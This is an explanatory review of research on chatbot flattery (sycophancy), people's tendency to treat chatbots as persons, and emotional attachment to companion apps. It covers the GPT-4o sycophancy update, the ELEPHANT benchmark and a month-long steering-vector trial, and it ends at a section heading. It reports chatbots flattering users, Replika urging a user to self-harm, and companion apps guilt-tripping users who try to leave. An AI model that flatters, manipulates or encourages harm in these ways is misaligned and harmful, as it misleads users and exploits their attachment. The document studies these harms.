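# Does emotional attachment to chatbots make their flattery more harmful?

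## Flattering chatbots and why people treat them as persons

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely used chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people now ask these programs questions they would once have asked a friend, such as whether they were wrong in a quarrel or whether to leave a partner.

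Chatbots tend to flatter their users, agreeing with them and praising them more than the facts allow, which researchers call sycophancy. Users also tend to treat chatbots as persons, sometimes to the point of growing attached to them. Flattery that might have little effect coming from a program the user regards as a tool might have much more coming from one that feels like a close friend. Researchers have only begun to test whether it does.

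### What counts as flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives the usual short definition of sycophancy: AI systems "agreeing with users even when that agreement is not warranted". This definition is difficult to apply mainly because it requires judging when agreement is warranted.

Flattery is easy to detect when a chatbot agrees with a false statement, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example of factual sycophancy to show the limit of older tests, which compared a model's answer with a known truth. It contrasts the example with a post from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault. The poster, two years into a relationship, had been pretending to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed. OpenAI's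 GPT-4o answered "not the asshole" and added that the poster's actions seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The user had stated no false fact, so comparing the reply with a known truth would not reveal the flattery, which protects the user's self-image as a decent person.

Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as preserving a user's "face" to excess. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A chatbot's reply can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them.

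Flattery and deserved praise are different, but they can look identical in writing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with a user who proposes a paper on flattering AI, to which Google's Gemini 3 Pro replied, "This is a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic." The praise may have been deserved, but one reply is not enough to tell. If the chatbot would have praised any proposal, the user learns nothing about this one from its praise. Opposite prompts can help test for this. For example, a user could ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, then ask in a new conversation whether they are getting shorter, and see whether it says yes both times.

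Empathy and politeness need similar care. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without endorsing the conclusion they have drawn from it, for example that a friend acted out of malice. It can also deliver a criticism gently. Empathy becomes a problem when comfort replaces judgement, and politeness when it softens a criticism so much that the user misses it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% thought sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that favouring a user's opinions counts, even when a model does it subtly through selective framing. When the behaviour was directed at the user as a person, they reliably recognised only blatant forms, such as unearned praise, and disagreed about softened feedback and a deferential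 tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating replies, found that people associate one facet of flattery, excitement, with good qualities in a chatbot, but not another, obsequiousness. It also found that perceived flattery is linked to perceived empathy, so a developer who makes a chatbot seem more empathetic may also make it seem more flattering.

Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers. Forty-four studied models that openly endorse a user's checkable error. Twelve covered open praise of the user's character or abilities, eleven covered open endorsement of the user's emotions, and one covered subtle deference to the user's competence. Flattery between friends is mostly of the last three kinds, which have been studied less.

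### How training on human ratings rewards agreement

Developers do not need to want a flatterer in order to get one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and the outline is common across the industry:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on examples of good answers that people or other models have written.
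2. They give the model a prompt and have it produce responses.
3. Reward signals score each response. Some signals track correctness or safety, and others track whether people like the answer.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less so.

When people provide the scores, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this procedure comes to reward agreement. Human raters prefer information that fits what they already believe, they reason towards conclusions that comfort them, and validation feels good at the moment of rating. So a reply that confirms the rater's view scores slightly higher than an equally competent reply that disputes it, and the algorithm cannot separate replies people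 liked because they were right from replies people liked because they agreed with them. The paper calls the general problem proxy failure. The developer wants answers that serve people over the long run but uses approval as a stand-in, and so gets a model tuned to approval.

Some direct evidence supports this account. Cheng and colleagues examined collections of paired responses in which people had marked the one they preferred, which developers use for this kind of training. In pairs answering requests for advice, 38% of the preferred responses validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred responses were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the researchers found no difference in how often the responses accepted the user's framing of the situation. Ratings therefore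 seem to contribute to flattery but are probably not its only source.

The best-known demonstration is an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users noticeably more than its predecessor, and OpenAI also described it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much weight given to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time.

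On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account that gave a more specific possible cause. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the new signal's effect.

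OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests that governed release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI also tried the model on a small share of real users, who liked it, and released it because of their response. OpenAI had thus used user approval both as part of the training target and as the check on the result. That kind of check is poorly suited to catching a model that has become too good at winning approval.

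### How much chatbots flatter

ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, uses a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules to compare models on four forms of social sycophancy. Validation is affirming the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness is hedging where clear guidance would help. Framing is accepting the user's assumptions without question, and moral sycophancy is siding with whoever is asking.

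For the first three, the researchers gave 11 models 3,027 open requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had found the poster at fault. They used GPT-4o, one of the 11, to label whether each reply showed the behaviour, and its labels largely matched those of three human experts who labelled a sample independently. The researchers scored human replies in the same way, so the results show how far models go beyond ordinary human tact.

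| Form | Advice requests: models | Advice requests: people | Posters at fault: models' excess over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 57 points |
| Framing | 88% | 60% | 34 points |

The fourth measure distinguishes flattery from a mere difference in norms between a model and Reddit's voters. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the community had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the perspective of the person in the wrong. A model with any consistent standard should not clear both parties. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of cases. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the smallest Llama model, so flattery at the average rate is not inherent to the technology.

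Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied parts of the benchmark to newer models, comparing the apps that the public uses with the programming interfaces that software developers and most researchers use. Across the four forms together, ChatGPT-5.3 gave sycophantic responses in 81.6% of cases in its app and 63.6% through the developer interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek's model was less sycophantic in its app, chiefly because the app cleared both sides of a conflict in 43% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the interface. These are raw rates with no human baseline subtracted, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. They suggest that laboratory studies often understate how much the American chatbots flatter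 ordinary users.

Klem and Peters also warn that some of what ELEPHANT scores as validation or indirectness may be appropriate sympathy or good manners. The moral measure is the least open to this objection of the four, since courtesy never requires a model to give two contradictory verdicts. A low score on one kind of flattery also does not predict a low score on another. Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a factual answer.

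### What flattery does to opinions

A benchmark of chatbot replies doesn't show how they affect readers. Cheng and colleagues tested these effects in separate experiments with more than 2,400 people, Stanford (2026) reports. The main evidence on political opinions comes from three experiments with a total of 3,285 participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

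In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their position on gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

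Talking to the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while talking to the disagreeing chatbot had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the flatterer also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed the flattering chatbot more and saw the disagreeing one as heavily biased. Because they regarded the flatterer as unbiased, they had little reason to discount its agreement.

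The third experiment tested two parts of flattery separately. Some chatbots supplied facts on the participant's side, and others validated the participant without offering any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for the shift in attitudes, and the validation accounted for the enjoyment, which may bring people back for more. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds outside politics, since a personal question, such as whether to cut off a sister, gives a chatbot few facts to select from.

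Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations with a chatbot that participants had no history with. Their finding that people prefer flattering chatbots also rests on a comparison with chatbots that argued back, so it may partly reflect a dislike of being contradicted by a stranger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* handles this better by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives without taking a side. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone.

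### Why people treat programs as persons

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. It takes very little to trigger it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a short animation that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s. Viewers watched a few triangles and a circle move about, and described a chase, with fear and an escape.

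People began treating computers as persons early. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, picked a matching template, and used it to turn the user's words into a question or a prompt to continue. It had no model of what the words meant. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers now call it the ELIZA effect when people read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

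In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gathered experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. In one, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people are kinder when they assess a colleague face to face. In debriefings, participants in this line of research denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

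In an experiment from the same group, reported in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Nass told some participants in advance that the computer's praise would be unrelated to how well they did. These participants were still in a better mood afterwards than those who received plain feedback, and they thought more highly of both their own performance and the computer. The praise affected them about as much as it affected participants who believed they had earned it. The study was small, and nobody today would see its program as a companion, but it shows that flattery from a machine can please people who know it is empty.

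In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise more in some situations than in others. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. People know from the inside what it is like to be human, so they draw on that knowledge first to explain something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person. The second is the need to understand and predict. Attributing a purpose to a machine that behaves unpredictably gives its owner some idea of what it will do next. The third is the need for company. People who lack human contact are more inclined to find it elsewhere, and Dohnány and colleagues also note that loneliness predisposes people to anthropomorphise gadgets.

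A modern chatbot scores high on all of these. It produces fluent language, which only people could do until recently, and as Freire and colleagues point out, listeners ordinarily take language as the expression of somebody's beliefs and feelings. Its inner workings are opaque even to its makers, so the easiest way to predict what it will do is often to assume something like "it thinks I am upset." It is also available at any hour. The theory also allows for differences between users that are unrelated to the chatbot, which matters for any claim about who is at risk.

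### Acting socially without believing in a mind

A woman who works in software and can roughly explain how a language model produces text might still spend her evenings telling a chatbot about her divorce. She might thank it, apologise when she has been short with it, and feel better afterwards, even though she doesn't believe it cares about her.

She treats the chatbot as a confidant without believing that it has a mind. Reeves and Nass's participants did something similar on a smaller scale. Freire and colleagues argue that people who know a current chatbot is a computational system may still respond as if it had a human-like mind. The bonds people form with radio and television figures, which psychologists call parasocial, do not depend on false beliefs either.

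Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, which covers mental capacities such as planning and self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel pain or pleasure. A user may believe a chatbot has a great deal of agency but no experience. This could matter for flattery, because compliments from a competent judge persuade for different reasons than compliments from a loving friend. Dohnány and colleagues cite one study, on a general knowledge task, in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious did. They consider there to be limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to sway.

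Many people rely on a chatbot without believing it is conscious. Researchers will miss these people if they ask users about that belief, and will overestimate how many users hold it if they only observe behavior.

### Measuring human-like cues

Users anthropomorphise a chatbot when they attribute human qualities to it. Human-like cues are the chatbot features that encourage this, such as a name, humour, stated feelings or claims of lived experience. Developers can add or remove these cues, and researchers measure them in two main ways.

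One approach is to count the cues in what models produce. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user converse with several leading models of the time, and had other models label each reply for 14 behaviours. The models behaved similarly, tending to use first-person pronouns and to build relationships, for example through empathy and validation. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed them.

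The other way is to vary the cues deliberately and see how people respond. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each following one of 16 scripts. Thirteen scripts called for a companionship behaviour, such as claiming emotions or a body, professing a personal bond with the user, or telling the user that a feeling is perfectly normal. Two called for the reverse, with the chatbot invalidating the user or pointing out that it was an AI, and one was neutral. The conversations ranged from factual questions to banter and emotional talk. A representative sample of 628 Americans rated the chatbots, followed by 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria.

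The companionship behaviours made the chatbots less likeable and less trusted, and in the larger study they also made the chatbots seem less human. Anthis and colleagues had not expected this, and it weakens the assumption that every human-like behaviour makes a chatbot more appealing. But the raters were reading transcripts of somebody else's conversation. Endearments that sound false to them may sound different to the person addressed, especially after months of talking with the chatbot, and these ratings can't measure that.

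## Emotional attachment to chatbots: what it is and what produces it

Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may confide in it, feel that it understands them, and miss it when the service is down. Researchers have mostly described this attachment with concepts that psychologists and sociologists developed for other relationships, such as audiences' fondness for television presenters or the bond between infants and their parents.

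### Parasocial relationships and attachment

In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl used the term "para-social" for the bonds that radio and television audiences form with the people they hear and watch. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a woman talked to the listener as though they were alone together. A regular listener could come to feel that he knew her well, although she did not know him and nothing he felt or did could change what she said next.

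A chatbot only partly fits this description. The relationship is still one-sided, since there is no good evidence that the chatbot returns the user's affection, but the chatbot does answer the user. The radio host could tell all her listeners that they were wonderful, but she could not take one listener's side in yesterday's quarrel with his sister. A chatbot can, which makes its flattery more specific than a presenter's could be.

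Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, thinks attachment theory is a better fit because a chatbot, unlike a celebrity, responds to the individual, is always available, and carries little risk of rejection. An article from Harvard D3, a research institute at the university, summarises his argument and describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

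Attachment theory began with John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who studied the bond between young children and the adults who look after them. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classical account, in which an attachment figure is both a safe haven, which gives comfort in distress, and a secure base, which gives someone the confidence to explore. An attached person seeks to be near the figure when upset and suffers when separated from it. Some researchers want to apply this definition strictly to chatbots, counting a user as attached only if they turn to the chatbot in distress, reliably find comfort there, and are significantly distressed to lose it.

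Bowlby's theory does not require the bond to be mutual in the way a friendship is. An infant is attached to a parent without looking after the parent in return. A chatbot's lack of reciprocity therefore does not rule out attachment to it. A user can also be attached to a chatbot within a parasocial relationship, because "parasocial" describes how the relationship is structured, while "attachment" describes what the user feels and does.

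Most studies of chatbots use a looser test of attachment than Bowlby's. They measure distress at separation, feeling understood, confiding, and reliance. People who show all of these probably have some emotional bond with the chatbot, but the bond could be much weaker than a child's to a parent.

### Dependence and the doubts about addiction

Someone can be attached to a chatbot without being dependent on it, just as most people are attached to their friends without harm. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* distinguishes several concepts that researchers often treat as the same. Trust concerns what a user expects of the chatbot's output, reliance is the decision to hand over a task or a judgement, and attachment concerns emotional closeness. The review reserves "dependence" for cases where the user's control is impaired or their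 daily life suffers. An emotionally dependent user, in this sense, keeps going back to the chatbot even though they enjoy it less than they did, or are losing sleep or friends because of it.

Some researchers have gone further and written about chatbot addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies on problematic AI use, found that many use the framework of behavioural addiction, and some take their criteria from psychiatry's diagnostic manual or from earlier work on gaming and social media. Addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

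Questionnaires adapted from gaming can mislead when applied to chatbot use. A programmer who consults a chatbot forty times a day and would be annoyed to lose it might score high without having a problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users that used the researchers' own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76%. With a rate that high, the questionnaire probably counted a good deal of ordinary use as dependence.

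The sceptics also doubt whether users are attached to chatbots. A user may turn to a chatbot when upset because nobody else is available at three in the morning. Sadness at losing a chatbot may not show attachment either, since people are also sad when a television series ends. Evidence of attachment should show that the user would not accept an equally capable chatbot as a replacement.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the team checked the posts against six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Relapse is the kind of impaired control that sceptics ask to see. The team found three main patterns of use: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot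 as a friend or partner, and endless question-and-answer loops. But nobody examined the writers clinically, and the team chose posts whose writers already suspected addiction, so the study can describe the trouble some users report but can't show how common it is.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also argue for treating intensive chatbot use within an addiction framework, but their viewpoint article relies on early clinical observations. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about addiction, but their case is weaker on attachment because the evidence for it comes from more kinds of study.

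Better questionnaires should help to settle both questions. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. According to Research@SMU (2026), they developed it in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, and Hartanto's group has a separate scale for dependency. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes also measuring how badly a person copes when one particular AI relationship changes or ends. Two users might be equally fond of a chatbot, but only one of them unable to adapt to losing it. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

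### Bonds with companion apps

Replika's maker, Luka, markets the app as an "AI companion that cares". Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. They used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the results. Users described Replika as comforting them in distress and encouraging them to grow. These roles correspond to Bowlby's safe haven and secure base. Some users had told it secrets they had never told a human. Laestadius and colleagues also found patterns of emotional dependence like those in dysfunctional human relationships.

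*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists features that may have encouraged this dependence, including Replika's human-like appearance, a relationship that seemed mutual, and Replika's expressions of intense needs and demands of its own. Ordinary tools don't express needs. A user who believes the chatbot will be lonely without them has a reason to come back even when they would rather not.

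Many of these users praised the app. In several posts, according to Scientific American's account of the research, users said Replika was better than real friends because it listened and did not judge. In the same set of posts, though, a user asked Replika whether they should cut themselves with a razor, and it answered that they should. A chatbot that never judges has much the same appeal as one that always agrees, and users may not be able to tell which one they have until they propose something dangerous.

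Replika in those years ran on much weaker technology than today's language models, so people evidently do not need a very capable chatbot to form a bond. The posts cannot show how many users were attached, because people who write about an app on a forum are likely to have strong feelings about it.

Changes to an app offer a better test, because they take away the particular companion but leave a working chatbot in its place. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes by De Freitas and colleagues. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days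 after.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common on both. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

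An earlier working paper on the Replika update, which *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites, found that posts related to mental health rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65% of the forum's posts. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are self-selected and probably heavier users than most, and that the study detected words rather than diagnoses.

The reaction was stronger among Replika's users, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. Surprise may also have contributed, since OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Luka had not. Even so, the posts are some evidence against the comparison with a cancelled television series, because Replika's users still had a chatbot and ChatGPT's users had a newer model, but many of them did not accept it as the same companion.

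Part of what ChatGPT's users missed may have been the flattery. GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many ways at once, so we cannot tell from the posts whether users missed the flattery or just a familiar manner. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) also studied communities of users who had lost chatbot companions to updates or shutdowns. They found that people's reactions depended on how final the loss seemed and how much agency and humanity they attributed to the companion.

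### A month with friendlier and colder chatbots

People who are already lonely or unusually sociable may seek out companion apps, so studies of those apps cannot easily show whether a chatbot's behaviour produces attachment. An experiment can test this by randomly assigning people to friendlier or colder chatbots, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did with 3,534 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

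The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot shows human-like cues and acts to build a bond, for example by gradually disclosing things about "itself". They could have instructed a chatbot to behave this way, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When a simulated user made requests such as "act more like a tool", the chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

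Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is writing. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer and *v* for the vector, the model continues from

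*h* + λ*v*

where λ is a number that sets the dose. To find *v*, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. An algorithm then searched for the vector that made the first reply more probable when added and less probable when subtracted. With this vector in place, requests to change manner moved the model by less than a quarter of a point.

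The model was Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's open-weight model, run at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. It was cold and formal at −1, behaved as Meta had trained it to at 0, and was most effusive at 1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, each step up made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking without making it less coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British census on age, gender and race, signed up for four weeks. Each talked to a chatbot at one dose for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also assigned people at random to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was after every conversation, and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. About nine in ten participants finished the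 trial. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The table compares people who received the two positive doses with people who received the two negative ones. Its figures show the difference between using a friendly chatbot and using a cold one, so they do not measure the effect of using a friendly chatbot rather than none.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
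|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.40 |
| Liking the chatbot | +5.44 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Feeling comfortable confiding in it | +2.47 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
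| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.93 |

The differences in attachment are modest, but they came from less than four hours of conversation over a month, with a chatbot the participants had not chosen. Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, the chatbot's manner must have caused the differences.

People who discussed their own lives scored 8.61 points higher on reliance and 6.66 points higher on confiding than people who debated policy. Both gaps were larger than those the chatbot's manner produced, and both widened over the month. For feeling understood, manner mattered more than topic. Memory made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot had a memory. People with a friendlier chatbot tended to think the chatbot remembered them even when it did not, which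 may be why real memory added so little.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, so more friendliness did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. It also fits the dislike of overt companionship behaviours that Anthis and colleagues found. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

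#### Liking fades and wanting grows

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in some addictions a person craves something they no longer much enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this separation. The friendly chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of the gap closed because people tired of the friendly chatbots, and the rest because they warmed to the cold ones. The feeling of being understood also declined over the month, fastest with the friendlier chatbots. Yet sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster at higher doses.

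The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they came to enjoy it less. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access to the chatbot. Attachment theory predicts distress before a separation, but people may also be sorry to finish a paid study they enjoyed, as 93% of these participants did. That cannot explain why sadness rose faster among people with friendlier chatbots, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

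Because questionnaires have limits, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay. In the month-long trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice those among people who had only one session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so something else could explain that difference. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly chatbots but were also frequent with the coldest, and overall the rates did not differ significantly between the friendly and cold groups.

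They also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants. For another 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile. One more person fit this profile for every 23 who had a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendly chatbot instead of debating policy with a cold one.

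"Dependency profile" is a strong name for this pattern. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. Emotional dependence means going back to the chatbot against one's better judgement, which the trial could not show because participants were paid to talk to it on a fixed schedule. The wish for future companionship is a closer measure of dependence. It was higher among people who had spent a month with a friendly chatbot, but a single session had no such effect.

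The friendly chatbots also made participants more likely to see their own chatbot as a friend and, only in the month-long trial, to believe that AI in general really is conscious. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious, and on average they still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. People can become attached to a chatbot without believing it has a mind, but the same chatbot behaviour seems to encourage both the attachment and the belief. A month with a friendly chatbot brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

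#### Flattery in the trials

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment at different doses of relationship-seeking, but they did not vary flattery separately or hold it constant. No group had a chatbot that was friendly but frank, or cold but flattering. When they ran the steered model on standard tests of sycophancy, its score rose continuously with the dose, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Those two doses lie just outside the range that participants experienced. People with friendlier chatbots therefore probably received more flattery as well, and some of their attachment may have come from being agreed with.

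The trials leave open whether attached users are easier to mislead. Participants completed weekly persuasion tasks, in which they discussed moral dilemmas or whether to give part of a bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues kept those results for a separate paper. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team's concern that encouragement which seems harmless at first could build attachment over time, and that attachment could make people more open to harmful suggestions. The team is investigating this by reading court documents and simulating conversations, but has not yet reported an answer.

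Researchers are studying general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many people start using for practical tasks and then turn to for emotional support, often within days. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, far more often through general-purpose assistants (68%) than through dedicated companion apps (5%). Research on Replika alone would therefore miss most of these people.

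### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could choose whether to say goodbye, but chatbots on some companion apps discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user and, after four replies from the companion, sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and classified the manipulative ones under six tactics.

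Some replies played on the fear of missing out. Others implied that the user was hurting the companion by abandoning it, asked questions that seemed to demand an answer, or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. The companions sent such replies after only a few messages, so the tactics do not depend on a long relationship. Because the user was a program, these recordings cannot show whether the replies make people more attached.

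They do show companies' products exploiting the habits that contribute to attachment. Most people find it rude to walk away from someone who has just asked them a question, and Reeves and Nass found that people show similar manners even to plain desktop computers. Appeals to the companion's hurt feelings probably work best on users who half believe it has feelings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to believe that.

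## What it means to say that attachment amplifies flattery

A companion app that persuades a user to keep chatting also exposes them to any flattery that follows. Attachment could make flattery more harmful by prolonging conversations, but it could also do so in other ways. A study that finds only that attached users are worse off cannot show which of these is responsible.

Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his brother after a quarrel over money. He describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells him that he was right. If he is attached to the chatbot, he could come off worse than an unattached user for any of these reasons:

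- The chatbot may flatter him more than it would flatter someone else who described the same quarrel.
- He may talk to it for longer and confide in it more, and so hear more flattery on more intimate subjects.
- Each flattering reply may change his mind more.
- He may talk less to people who would disagree with him, such as a friend who knows both brothers.

In ordinary speech, all of these count as attachment amplifying flattery. In the strict sense, it does so only if the same reply affects an attached user more than an unattached one. The distinction matters because a developer could shorten conversations without making any single reply less persuasive.

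### Four routes from attachment to harm

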